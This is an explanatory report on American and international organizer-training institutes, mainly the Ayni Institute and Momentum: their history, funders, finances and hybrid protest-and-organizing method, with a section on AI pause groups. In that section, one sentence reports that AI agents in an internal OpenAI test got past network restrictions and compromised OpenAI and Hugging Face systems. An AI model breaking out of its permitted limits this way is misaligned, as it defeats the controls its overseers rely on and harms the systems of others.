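# Organizer-training institutes, the climate movement and AI pause activism

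## What is an organizer-training institute?

An organizer-training institute mainly teaches people to recruit and lead others and to plan campaigns, whatever their cause. Most students already belong to a group such as a union local, a neighborhood association or an environmental organization. They take a course lasting from a few days to a couple of weeks, then go home to use what they learned. The United States has had such institutes since the 1930s, and their students have taken part in the labor, civil rights, consumer and environmental movements.

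A movement incubator is a training institute that also helps a founding team design and launch a new organization. The best-known recent American example is Momentum, which trained the founders of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Movement Metrics Research's *What is Momentum?* describes it as both a training institute and a movement incubator, and a profile on the Center for the Working Poor's website calls it "a nonprofit for nonprofits."

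Neither kind of body is a campaign group, which wants something specific from a particular government or company. The Midwest Academy, a school for organizers, honored both the Sunrise Movement and Starbucks Workers United when it celebrated its fiftieth anniversary, according to The Nation's *The Midwest Academy Is Still Training the Organizers*. Sunrise wants climate legislation and Starbucks Workers United wants union contracts, but both can use a course on how to choose a target or run a meeting.

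A funder pays for organizer training but doesn't provide it. The difference shows when demand for training surges. After white supremacists attacked racial justice protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, people all over the country asked Kazu Haga, a teacher of nonviolence in Oakland, California, for training, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Five Ways Funders Can Support Social Movements*. A grant could have paid his fares, but it could not have produced ten more experienced trainers within days.

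Programs for researchers and policy experts teach different skills from organizer-training institutes. The Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars fellowship (MATS) trains AI safety researchers, some of whom go on to work at AI companies such as Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Fellows learn how to study AI systems, not how to bring strangers to a meeting or what to say so that they come back.

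Some organizations are only partly training institutes. The Industrial Areas Foundation, which dates from the 1940s, is part school and part federation because it runs courses and also keeps permanent ties with a network of local organizations.

### Mobilizing and organizing

Much of what these schools teach rests on the distinction between mobilizing and organizing that the political scientist Hahrie Han drew in her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. Mobilizing means getting people who already agree with you to do something, such as sign, donate, call or march. The organization makes the task as easy as it can and counts how many people did it. Organizing means developing people's skills and their desire to do more, and connecting them to one another in a lasting group. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of the book for campaigners, describes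 mobilizers as investing in membership and organizers as investing in members.

In *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), a Scholars Strategy Network podcast interview, Han describes two environmental groups that each wanted supporters to write letters to the editor. One built a web template that only required supporters to enter a name, pick a local paper from a list and click. The other emailed supporters to ask who was willing, then paired each volunteer with someone else in the same community and had them write the letter together. The template was probably the better way to get letters, but the pairing helped people get to know each other, and Han thinks activists stay more for each other than for the issue.

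Han told Good Authority that she compared pairs of local chapters from two national organizations, one in health and one in environmental politics. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue, sat in similar communities and drew similar recruits, but one got much more activity out of its members. The busier chapters both mobilized and organized. Groups that only mobilized had long lists of people but no deep commitment from them, while groups that only organized had a few committed members and could not reach beyond them. Han also ran field experiments, in which people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and come to meetings when an organization treated them like friends, by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past. Confidentiality agreements required her to disguise the two organizations, so outsiders cannot check her findings against the chapters themselves.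 She measured activism, so her findings do not show whether the busier chapters also won more.

Barack Obama's presidential campaigns used the same mixture on a far larger scale. In 2012, by Han's figures, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in a total of 2.2 million volunteers. Han and her co-author interviewed Alex Waters, who is quadriplegic and could not knock on doors or dial a phone. He thought the campaign had made a mistake when it asked him to be a field organizer. The recruiters told him that volunteers would do those tasks, and that his job was to find and develop the people who would lead them. Organizer-training institutes teach this job. By his numbers, Waters became one of the campaign's most successful organizers.

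Mobilizing relies on people who already agree with a cause, but organizing can sometimes win over people who don't. Han cites the sociologist Ziad Munson, who studied front-line activists in the American anti-abortion movement and found that about 47 percent of them had been pro-choice or had no view on abortion when they joined. They had joined for social reasons, such as being new in town and wanting friends. If the pattern holds for other causes, a movement with few convinced supporters can gain more by recruiting people who don't yet agree with it.

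### Structure and mass protest

Organizers disagree about where their power comes from. Momentum's guide for trainees, adapted in Movement Metrics Research's *Changing dominant institutions*, sorts organizers into two traditions.

Structure-based organizing builds lasting local organizations and leaders to win specific demands, as unions and community groups do. The organizer looks for people who share an interest, talks to them one at a time, forms committees and puts pressure on whoever can grant the demand. Dues and grants provide fairly steady funding. An early example is the Back of the Yards Neighborhood Council in Chicago, in which the organizer Saul Alinsky brought families together across ethnic and religious lines to improve their district.

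Mass protest organizing uses large or dramatic public action to change opinion quickly, usually without a fixed membership. Its demands are often symbolic, its income jumps during big events and then falls, and many of its leaders come from the people who show up. One of the guide's examples is the 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, by Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC). The SCLC moved from city to city, setting off disruptions that the federal government would have to respond to, and did not try to build local organizations.

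Mass protest overlaps with mobilizing in Han's sense, but Han's mobilizer makes the action easy, while people who join a sit-in risk arrest. The mass protest tradition also has its own mass trainings and small "affinity groups" whose members act together. The guide describes its two traditions as poles of a spectrum. That division also suited Momentum, which was offering a hybrid of the two.

The two camps have criticized each other for decades. Common Dreams (2016) describes an argument between Alinsky and a roomful of students who asked how his "stop-sign victories" added up to larger change. He asked in return whether their headlines left any solid organizations behind.

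Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward took the students' position much further in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a study of four American revolts, including the strikes of the 1930s and the civil rights movement. Mark and Paul Engler set out the argument in Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*. On this view, poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions, and the outbreaks come from large economic and political changes that no organizer controls. Organizers tend to dampen these outbreaks because they are busy building an organization and worried about its survival. For example, unions in the 1930s mostly tried to limit strikes.

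If Piven and Cloward are right, a school for organizers is mostly irrelevant and may do harm. The Englers reply that conditions and skill both matter. Nobody can create an uprising at will, but people can learn to recognize when conditions favor one, to stage an action that draws others in, and to escalate once protests are under way. Paul Engler has a stake in that answer because he helped found Momentum. Still, Piven's own career gives it some support, since she and Cloward set up an organization to register low-income voters and wrote the foreword to a manual for grassroots organizers.

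### The older schools

Myles Horton opened the Highlander Folk School in Monteagle, Tennessee, in 1932. According to the King Institute's *Highlander Folk School*, the school began with labor and adult education and had turned to race relations by the early 1950s, when few other places in the South allowed integrated meetings. In August 1955, Rosa Parks attended a two-week desegregation workshop there led by the activist and teacher Septima Clark, according to the Library of Congress. Four months later, Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery. Clark and her colleagues also created Citizenship Schools, which taught Black southerners to read and to use their right to vote. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference took over the Citizenship Schools in 1961, the year Tennessee revoked Highlander's charter on false charges, and they eventually taught about 100,000 adults. Horton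 reopened Highlander in Knoxville, where Bob Moses and other organizers from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee trained in 1962 before registering voters in Mississippi, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Myles Horton*. Horton concluded from this experience that a school can multiply leaders best while a movement is already under way.

Alinsky founded the Industrial Areas Foundation in 1940 to carry the Back of the Yards method to other places. For a long time it taught mostly by apprenticeship. Its organizer Fred Ross trained Cesar Chavez in California, and Alinsky started a formal school only late in his life, as SNAC's *Industrial Areas Foundation* notes. After he died in 1972, his successors set out to make organizing a profession, and their training included a ten-day national course, according to the foundation's *History*.

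Heather Booth had spent time at Alinsky's foundation before she started the Midwest Academy, and she told The Forge that she wanted to combine the spirit of the 1960s movements with the practical side of community organizing. She paid for it with the settlement she won after her employer fired her for defending a clerical worker. The Midwest Academy's *About Us* dates the founding to 1972 and the first two retreats to 1973. Its students came from unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and statewide citizens' organizations, and its main teaching tool was a Strategy Chart for planning a campaign. The Academy says it has reached more than 50,000 organizers, but that figure includes everyone who attended a session and doesn't show what they did afterward. Jackie Kendall, who directed the Academy for 28 years, helped design and teach the first "Camp Obama" courses in 2007, for volunteers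 going to Iowa.

The fourth ancestor is Otpor ("Resistance"), a Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000 and whose veterans then taught their methods abroad. Srdja Popovic, one of its founders, helped train the activists who led Georgia's Rose Revolution in 2003 and Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, RFE/RL reported. He and Slobodan Djinovic went on to found CANVAS, the Center for Applied Nonviolent Action and Strategies, in Belgrade. Its courses deal more with overall strategy than with running single protests, and *School for Revolutionaries*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, reports 123 workshops in 46 countries over ten years. People tend to repeat the success stories, but the Carnegie Council also lists Belarus among the countries whose activists learned from Otpor, and the government there did not fall.

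### AI pause activism

AI pause activism is public campaigning to halt or suspend the development of the most advanced AI systems. Campaigners fear that companies will build a "superintelligence," an AI that exceeds human abilities, and lose control of it. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is an international network of local groups that calls for a temporary pause. Stop AI split from PauseAI in 2024. PauseAI says this happened because its leaders would not let two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, carry out illegal direct actions. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls Stop AI the most radical of the groups, and Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI. Stop the AI Race, which the activist Michaël Trazzi leads, has asked for an international agreement under which companies could keep running their existing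 models but would stop training larger ones. In November 2026 its supporters rallied for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, according to an AFP report in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). The allied British group Pull the Plug instead wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported.

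These groups' marches in London and San Francisco in 2026 drew hundreds of people, while other causes have drawn far larger crowds in London. Do they lack money, public demand, or people who know how to build a movement?

The three explanations would look different in practice. If skill is the problem, newcomers join after alarming news and then leave because nobody knows how to keep them involved. If money is the problem, capable organizers exist but do the work in the evenings, after their paid jobs. If most people don't want a pause very much, few will come to meetings even when the organizer is well trained and well paid.

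In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, gave a longer list of what the movement might lack: grievances, trigger events (sudden events that draw wide attention to an issue), leaders with a story to tell, resources, and political openings. Training is not listed separately, though it could fall under leaders or resources. The group attributed much of the movement's absence to weak public demand, because people were then more taken with their chatbots than afraid of them and AI had not yet had a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Campaigners have since had at least a candidate for such an event. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* recounts that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI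 company.

The three explanations are also hard to distinguish. Good organizers raise money, money pays for trainers, and Munson's work on anti-abortion activists suggests that a welcoming local group can create some of the demand it needs. A small crowd alone is consistent with any of the three explanations.

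## How did the Ayni Institute and Momentum begin, and who paid for them?

The Ayni Institute, a training and research organization near Boston, started with a single course in 2012. Momentum began as an Ayni project in 2014 and became a separate nonprofit in 2017. Together they spent about $2.6 million in 2024, which is modest for two groups whose students have started national organizations. Their accounts give a rough idea of what a school for organizers costs and which donors will pay for one.

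### The founders

Paul Engler had worked in both traditions that Momentum later tried to combine. He took part in the global justice protests outside international summits and watched the movement collapse after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He then followed his brothers into the labor movement and learned structure-based organizing at Unite Here Local 11, a union in Los Angeles. According to Momentum's own history, which Movement Metrics Research reprints in its *Overview*, he came across the Serbian group Otpor while studying social movements and thought it had found a way to combine the two traditions.

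In 2006 Engler tried Otpor's methods with a coalition of immigrant rights groups that brought more than 1.2 million people into the streets. A coalition of that size has many organizers, so it is hard to say how much his methods added to the turnout. The same year he invited Ivan Marovic, one of Otpor's leaders, to a training for immigrant rights leaders. Carlos Saavedra, a young organizer from Boston, attended the training.

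Saavedra, an undocumented immigrant from Peru, lobbied the Massachusetts legislature to give undocumented students the lower tuition that other residents paid, but Governor Mitt Romney vetoed the measure in 2004. In 2008 Saavedra co-founded United We Dream, a national network of young immigrants, according to the profile *Ayni Institute* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. United We Dream pressed President Obama to create Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which protects from deportation many people who came to the country as children.

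After that victory, Saavedra wanted to work out why the campaign had succeeded and teach other activists what he had learned. He found few places to do so, and the existing courses mostly took people already in an activist network, according to VICE's *These Activists Are Training Every Movement That Matters* (2019). Highlander and the Midwest Academy were still teaching, so the shortage he noticed was probably in access to training.

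Engler and Saavedra got to know each other in 2013 at the James Lawson Institute, a symposium on organizing strategy. It is named after James Lawson Jr., a follower of Martin Luther King Jr. who taught some of the sessions. Saavedra told VICE that he read theories of protest "for breakfast" but that Engler was "way more obsessed." Engler had noticed that organizers tend to know only their own strategy and seldom compare it with others. He and Saavedra began talking with other organizers about starting a training program.

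By then Engler had helped form coalitions for immigrant rights in 2007 and for universal health care in 2009, and another, 99Rise, in 2011. He wrote in the Center for the Working Poor's *The Center has had some Organizational Babies* that most had either fallen apart or taken on a life of their own. The others who joined the founding team had had similar disappointments. Max Berger came from Occupy Wall Street, which spread around the world and fell apart within months. Belinda Rodriguez came from the climate movement, where students had started fossil fuel divestment campaigns across the country but hadn't gotten the laws they wanted.

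They ran the first Momentum trainings in 2014 and invited people they already knew. One was Stephen Brackett, lead singer of the band Flobots, who thought protest chants had become stale and created a session on writing songs for demonstrations. In 2015, a grant from the Cultures of Resistance Network paid for a full-time coordinator to take the course to more states, according to the network's *Movement Mastery*. Momentum hired its first executive director, Lissy Romanow, in January 2017. By then, more than ten years had passed since Marovic's training, and Engler had spent many of them studying and adapting the Serbian model.

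### How the two bodies relate

Sources date Ayni's founding to 2012, 2013 or 2016. Saavedra's first course, Movement Mastery, took place in 2012, and the organization then used the name Movement Mastery Institute for some years. InfluenceWatch dates Saavedra's founding of the organization behind the course to 2013, but it cites the same page of Ayni's website for both 2012 and 2013, so the difference may only reflect loose dating. Ayni received its nonprofit status in 2016, according to *Ayni Institute*, a profile on the donation site Every.org.

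Ayni describes itself as an "institute of institutes." *Ayni Institute & Momentum*, by Engler, Lasoff and Lapidous, quotes its account of how this came about. Saavedra met Engler, Romanow and others, and they looked for people with new ideas about organizing and built courses around them. Momentum was one of these courses, and others covered decentralized organizations, incubating a movement before its public launch, and 5,000 years of history in six days.

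Ayni also acts as a fiscal sponsor, meaning it receives and manages money for projects that don't have their own tax-exempt status. It has done this for a project of the immigrant rights group Movimiento Cosecha in East Boston, according to Give Freely, a website that summarizes charities' tax filings. Some of Ayni's income therefore pays for work other than training.

Momentum had to rely on Ayni in its first years because it was not a legal entity. It became one in 2017, according to Cause IQ, and the Internal Revenue Service recognized it as tax-exempt in 2018, according to Granted AI's *Momentum Community*. The founders stayed with Ayni, which Saavedra runs and where Engler is an unpaid officer. None of Momentum's filings from 2018 to 2024 lists either man as a director. Momentum's treasurer in 2018, Seth Woody, later became the Sunrise Movement's director in Iowa. Because Ayni and Momentum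 were one organization until 2017, both get credit for some of the same groups, including Cosecha.

### What Momentum cost

Momentum's main course was a three-day retreat. A VICE reporter visited one in August 2019 on a farm about 100 miles north of Manhattan, where two dozen activists took turns cooking and discussed strategy in small groups. They came from organizations such as MoveOn, which organizes mostly online, and Iowa Citizens for Community Improvement. By then Momentum had trained more than 1,500 people in at least 30 states, and some of the groups it trained had begun to run their own courses.

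It did this with a staff of seven and no office. Romanow worked from her home in New Haven, Connecticut, and traveled for a week or two every month, usually sleeping on people's couches to leave more money for the trainings. Momentum charged tuition but gave financial help to people who could not afford it.

Saavedra and Engler both complained to VICE that donors did not yet consider training organizers as important as funding the organizations those organizers belong to. Momentum's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Momentum Community*, suggest that the complaint was fair in 2019 and weaker afterward. Program income in the table is money Momentum earned from its own work, such as tuition.

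| Year | Total income | Program income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $516,000 | $44,000 | $397,000 |
| 2019 | $637,000 | $163,000 | $577,000 |
| 2020 | $1,477,000 | $57,000 | $653,000 |
| 2021 | $742,000 | $0 | $733,000 |
| 2022 | $1,389,000 | $20,000 | $1,229,000 |
| 2023 | $1,981,000 | $84,000 | $1,506,000 |
| 2024 | $1,401,000 | $35,000 | $1,625,000 |

Donations roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020, possibly because Sunrise had become well known by then, or because the protests after the police killing of George Floyd brought a lot of money to activist groups. If Sunrise's fame was the reason, donors gave the training substantial funding only after they had seen what its students could do. In that case, a new institute would first have to get through several years with little money, as Momentum did.

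Momentum also came to depend almost entirely on donors. Its programs brought in a quarter of its income in 2019 but only 2.5 percent in 2024.

A very rough estimate from the early figures is that Momentum spent about $1,900 per trainee in 2019, including staff and everything else it did. This assumes it trained about 300 people a year. A single mid-sized foundation could fund a training institute of that size. People like Engler and Saavedra, who had run campaigns for years before they taught anyone else, were scarcer than funding.

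### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was one of the early supporters. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, but all of its grants to Ayni and Momentum came from its criminal justice reform program.

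| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Ayni | $110,000 | A new course on "movement ecology" |
| July 2016 | Ayni | $40,000 | A Momentum training for Black organizers |
| December 2016 | Ayni | $250,000 | Research and training on movement ecology and on measuring movements |
| October 2018 | Momentum | $15,000 | A training in the South for organizers of color |
| March 2019 | Ayni | $264,000 | Coaching and training on strategy, leadership and growth |
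| October 2019 | Momentum | $25,000 | A training for Black organizers |
| July 2020 | Momentum | $9,000 | A reunion of organizers from the Black Momentum trainings |
| January 2021 | Ayni | $100,000 | Coaching and training for criminal justice groups |
| 2021 | Ayni | $480,000 over three years | Research on movements and online courses |

These grants total about $1.24 million for Ayni and $49,000 for Momentum, although the July 2016 grant to Ayni also paid for a Momentum training. InfluenceWatch puts all grants to Ayni at $6.2 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied perhaps a fifth of that money.

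Open Philanthropy explained its first grant most fully, in its *Ayni Institute — Movement Ecology Training*. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the criminal justice program, thought that reform groups achieved less than they could because they lacked a common language and coordination. Movement ecology describes the different approaches that groups take to social change and how they can help one another. Ayni was to teach it to leaders from criminal justice, two other large reform fields and elsewhere, then bring them back together some months later. The money went through another nonprofit, Centro Presente, and Good Ventures' *Ayni Institute — Movement Ecology Training* lists the amount as $115,000.

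Cockburn had taken an Ayni course and talked to others who had. She admired its teaching and expected the new course to help at least some participants a great deal. Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could fail. Ayni might choose the wrong participants, they might not find the course useful, the extra work might not improve the theory, and a teaching style that suited organizers might put off people from other backgrounds.

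Later grants came with less explanation. The one for Black organizers was a "no-process" grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute — Momentum Training*, which meant that Cockburn could recommend it on her own judgment without the usual discussion and written reasoning. The largest grant of 2016 and Open Philanthropy's $15,000 grant to Momentum were made the same way, under the new name "discretionary." This lets a funder act quickly on small, low-risk grants, but much of the early support rested on the opinion of one satisfied former student, so the grants are weak evidence that the training worked.

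Open Philanthropy's December 2016 grant paid for an attempt to find better evidence. Ayni was to look for ways to measure how well a group can create or use trigger events to change public opinion, and how well it can take in the people who turn up afterward. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute — Movement Ecology and Metrics* (2017), some donors avoided social movements because they could not measure them, and Open Philanthropy hoped that good measures would bring those donors in. Engler, Sophie Lasoff and Daniela Lapidous later wrote a report for Ayni on measuring movements, which the Movement Metrics Research website accompanies. The three were thus judging movements partly by standards that their own institute taught.

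Momentum's three grants were small and went mostly to organizers of color. Good Ventures' *Momentum — Criminal Justice Reform Trainings (2019)* notes that many people planning to attend the 2019 course already worked on criminal justice. The 2020 money brought alumni together to draw lessons from past and present movements, according to Good Ventures' *Momentum — Criminal Justice Reform Trainings (2020)*. Ayni received a grant in January 2021 to coach other criminal justice groups, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute — Criminal Justice Reform Coaching (2021)*.

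In November 2021 Open Philanthropy began moving its criminal justice work into a separate fund, Just Impact. In *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021), Cockburn described a New Orleans group that won major changes in law and policy soon after it received more money. She thought the money worked so fast because the group was already able to use it. Her example supports the view that some movements mainly lack money, though a funder is more likely to remember cases where funding worked.

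### Other donors

Momentum gradually found larger supporters. According to Granted AI, the Heising-Simons Foundation gave $100,000 a year from 2022 to 2024, and the Mertz Gilmore Foundation, the Penney Family Fund and the Fund for Nonviolence gave smaller sums. The Ford Foundation approved $400,000 in April 2024 and added $175,000 in June 2025, according to its *Momentum Community, Inc*. Averaged over its two years, the Ford grant equals about a fifth of Momentum's 2024 income. It ended in August 2026, so Momentum needs to renew or replace it.

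Ayni has a more varied set of donors. It received $4.9 million from 31 funders between 2020 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Ayni Institute Inc*. The largest was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $1.2 million. Wealthy people often give through accounts at community foundations, so the original donors may not be public. The second largest was the Center for Action and Contemplation, a Christian organization in New Mexico, which gave almost $1.1 million. Much of its money was for small groups that combine contemplation with social action, which is different work from teaching people to run a campaign.

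The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate protest, also gave Ayni $163,000 for training in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch. Donors who care about one cause will evidently pay a general school to train people for it.

### What they do now

Ayni's tax filing for 2025, which the Internal Revenue Service received in August 2026, reports income of $2.24 million, spending of $1.38 million and assets of $4.59 million, according to Grantable. Income rose 65 percent in a year. Saavedra and his deputy, Fhatima Paulino, each earned $65,000. Course fees made up only 9 percent of income in 2024, according to Impala's *AYNI INSTITUTE INC*.

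In *We Built New Trainings for the Times We're Living In* (2025), a mailing to supporters, Saavedra announced five Ayni trainings and two workshops for 2026. Marovic, whom Engler had brought in twenty years earlier to train immigrant rights leaders, was to teach the first, a three-day course on planning campaigns. Another course covered movement strategy. Ayni now gives at least as much of its calendar to keeping leaders from burning out, with four of the seven offerings on leadership in hard times, rest and renewal, personal transitions or stress.

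It also teaches people how to start organizations. Saavedra described the new Organizational and Project Design Lab in *Scale & Incubate* (2025). This six-week online course covers mass training, other ways to grow, and frontloading, in which a small team settles a movement's story, strategy and structure before the public launch. Saavedra wrote that Ayni had coached groups through this process for more than a decade. He moved the course's start from September to March 2026 because so many people were interested. Participants worked on projects in their own organizations.

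Momentum's present work is less clear. Romanow left in July 2022, and Amanda Saich took over, first as interim director. Give Freely's *Momentum Community Inc* lists 11 employees and 20 volunteers for 2022. In 2024 Momentum spent $224,000 more than it took in, but still had almost $1.5 million in net assets, close to a year's spending.

Momentum may no longer incubate new groups. In 2019 it was training several that planned to launch within a year. Open Philanthropy called it a "movement incubator" in 2020, as does an undated description on the website of The Change Agency, an Australian training organization. By 2022, however, Momentum described its programs to the tax authorities as research, training and coaching. Coaching could include helping a founding team, so this doesn't prove that it has stopped. Ayni's Design Lab is now more clearly aimed at people who want to start an organization,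 but it is a six-week online course and gives a team much less help than Momentum gave the founders of Sunrise.

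## What did Momentum teach, and how did it help start new groups?

Momentum taught organizers to prepare for the sudden bursts of public interest that most movements waste. Its hybrid model uses dramatic protest to draw people in and structure-based organizing to keep them. The theory includes both an account of where power comes from and instructions for launching a national organization.

Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra explained Momentum's method in nine YouTube videos about ten years ago. Brendan Montague, editor of the British environmental magazine The Ecologist, summarized them in *Movement power*. The videos had only 8,700 views when he wrote the summary, but the founders of Extinction Rebellion had adopted the method.

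### Power and support

Momentum taught a "social view" of power, in which rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. It contrasted this with what it called the monolithic view, held by many people, in which power is a pyramid and whoever sits at the top controls everyone below. Ayni Institute's *Views of power* gives the example of a boss whose workers all stay home, which leaves him with his title but no one to rule.

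Rulers get this cooperation through institutions, which Momentum called pillars of support. Examples in Ayni Institute's *Doing the work* include the police, the army, banks, schools, churches and the media. Ordinary people staff all of them, so a movement can weaken a pillar by persuading those people to stop cooperating. Engler told trainees to concentrate on the pillars and not on "the guy on top." He expected the police and soldiers to change sides last, which was one reason he insisted on nonviolence.

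Under this theory, an organizer using Momentum's method talks mainly to the public, not to whoever can grant the demand, and expects officials to follow. The theory fits dictatorships best, because a dictator whose soldiers stop obeying will probably fall. An elected government can lose the support of millions and still stay in office until the next election. A company may hardly need the general public if its customers, staff and investors are content.

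Momentum divided a movement's supporters into passive and active. Passive supporters agree with the cause and may tell a pollster so, post about it or go to a protest once or twice. Active supporters repeatedly do things such as attending meetings, giving money or voting with the issue in mind. Engler and Saavedra also placed the whole public on a spectrum with nine positions, from the movement itself through three kinds of neutrals to the core opposition. An organizer was supposed to work out where a group stood and make a request that suited its position. A friendly neutral might sign a petition but probably won't risk arrest.

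Momentum based its estimate of how many active supporters a movement needs on research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. No nonviolent campaign in their data failed once 3.5 percent of the population took a sustained part in it. Engler put the American equivalent at more than 11 million people. The finding concerns the overthrow of dictatorships, as Ayni Institute's *Active & passive support* acknowledges, but Momentum also used it as a guide for other causes.

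Using the figure this way has two problems. People like to join a campaign that is about to win, so a large crowd may be partly a result of success. Momentum also counted regular donors and issue voters as active supporters. By that standard, both sides of the American abortion debate must have passed 3.5 percent long ago, and they can't both win.

### Polarization and demands

Momentum wanted its trainees to divide the public on purpose. A dramatic action confronts people who have not thought much about an issue with the question "Which side are you on?" Some neutral people become supporters and some passive supporters become active, but others join the opposition. Engler and Saavedra still thought this could be progress, because a movement can't win over people who aren't paying attention.

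The opposition may also discredit itself as it grows. Momentum's guide for trainees cited the Westboro Baptist Church, whose protests against gay people encouraged its own members and repelled almost everyone else. In Selma, Alabama, in 1965, police attacked civil rights marchers who had crossed the Edmund Pettus Bridge. The march disrupted the town, but it also showed the country how brutal the police were, and many people who saw it sided with the marchers.

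Momentum measured escalation by disruption and sacrifice. Disruption gets people's attention, and sacrifice gives the protesters moral authority. An action that causes much disruption but involves little sacrifice can easily backfire. George Lakey, a veteran activist who reviewed Mark and Paul Engler's book *This Is an Uprising* for Common Dreams, remembered blocking a city street on a Friday afternoon and shrugging off the drivers who couldn't pick up their children from school. The Englers argue that protesters can offset some of the resentment such disruption causes by taking risks themselves.

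Polarization can still seriously harm a movement. After the student sit-ins of the 1960s, the Ku Klux Klan revived and white supremacists gained power in several southern states. Civil rights leaders had to trust that the rest of the country would turn against these groups. Engler also described a protest in Quebec City where people threw Molotov cocktails in a supposedly nonviolent zone. Unions and churches that had joined the coalition then left it, according to The Ecologist.

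Growing opposition doesn't show whether an action has worked, because it could mean that the action got the public's attention or that it mostly annoyed people. To find out, an organizer would need to survey neutral people before the action and survey the same people again afterward to see whether they had become more supportive or more opposed. Without such a survey, organizers can easily explain away a failure as healthy polarization.

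The choice of demand affects which way people move. An instrumental demand asks a decision-maker for something specific, such as body cameras for police officers or an end to a tax loophole. Winning one can bring a real benefit, but few people will march for it. A symbolic demand, such as "no more deportations," expresses a larger idea that people understand immediately, but it may take many years to win. Momentum thought that mobilizing people and changing what the public considered reasonable along the way mattered more than winning the demand itself.

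Some demands seek a specific change and also symbolize a larger issue. The Fight for $15 called for a $15 minimum wage and stood for the idea that anyone who works should earn enough to live on. Climate activists made one pipeline, Keystone XL, a symbol of the whole fossil fuel economy. Mahatma Gandhi's campaign against the British salt tax also worked this way, since everyone in India used salt and could see the injustice of taxing it.

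Saavedra had learned to do this in Massachusetts. Lower tuition for undocumented students mattered a lot to the students but little to most voters, so the campaigners kept the benefit the same but called their bill the Massachusetts DREAM Act, after a federal proposal that polled well and reminded people of the American dream.

A symbolic demand such as "no more deportations" is little help to a movement's members when they have to decide whether to accept a politician's offer of half of what they want. Another organization often still has to turn the slogan into a law.

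### Trigger events and the whirlwind

A trigger event can come from outside a movement, as when a political announcement outrages people, but activists can also try to create one. Engler gave the example of six people interrupting a speech by President Obama. Supporters of the federal DREAM Act took a quieter approach and encouraged immigrants to donate blood. Anyone who objected would have had to explain why hospitals should turn away donors. The donations also undercut the idea that immigrants were a burden on the country.

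Nobody can predict which action will catch on, so Engler and Saavedra recommended staging many small ones. Several trigger events in a row may produce what Momentum called a moment of the whirlwind. The Englers define this in their book as a burst of activity that spreads beyond the control of any one organization and draws in people with no ties to existing groups.

The phrase "moment of the whirlwind" goes back to Nicholas von Hoffman, an organizer who worked for Saul Alinsky. He had been holding meetings for months when the Freedom Rides of 1961 became national news, with Black and white activists riding buses together through the South to protest segregation at bus terminals. People packed the church for von Hoffman's next meeting. According to The Ecologist, he told Alinsky that they were in such a moment and needed to rethink everything.

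Engler thought activists could bring such moments about by "prophetic promotion," which means announcing something far larger than they can organize themselves, so that the announcement encourages enough people to turn up. Serbia's Otpor did this when it promised a general strike to make the government accept an election result. The method is risky, because a general strike that nobody joins makes a movement look weak. Most of the course's examples were announcements that succeeded. There must have been many failed ones that nobody remembers, so an organizer can't judge from the examples how likely the method is to work.

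### The cycle of momentum

The cycle of momentum is a way to use these bursts of attention. A group escalates by taking disruptive action. It then absorbs the people who respond, bringing them into teams and training them, before preparing for the next round. Each round should leave the movement with more active members and more public sympathy, so it can attempt something larger.

Momentum stressed that interest will fall after every peak. Volunteers who expect steady growth may conclude that the movement has failed, and leave. If they know that a quiet period is coming, they can spend it training people and planning the next action.

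Escalation requires members who will take risks and leaders who will let them. Unions and community organizations often hesitate to escalate because they have a lot to lose. Workers who strike can lose their jobs and their children's health insurance, and a sit-in can ruin a useful relationship with a politician. But few new people will hear of a group that never escalates, even if its trainings are excellent.

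Absorption requires an easy first step and a plan for what comes next. Saavedra learned this when he helped send out a call to action and 400 students turned up. Nobody had arranged to collect their phone numbers, and he had no plan for the following week. In 2010, by contrast, a DREAM Act campaigner appeared on Spanish-language television in a T-shirt with a number for viewers to text. The campaign received 5,000 texts, and its organizers could then invite those people to protests.

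Momentum also wanted an "elevator" for the keenest recruits, so that someone ready to run a team did not have to spend a year handing out leaflets first, according to *Tomorrow Movement*, Commons Library's account of an Australian youth group built on the model. Some leaders dislike this because it threatens their control. Saavedra admitted that if an organization with 100 members takes in 200 more, the newcomers could vote out the people who recruited them.

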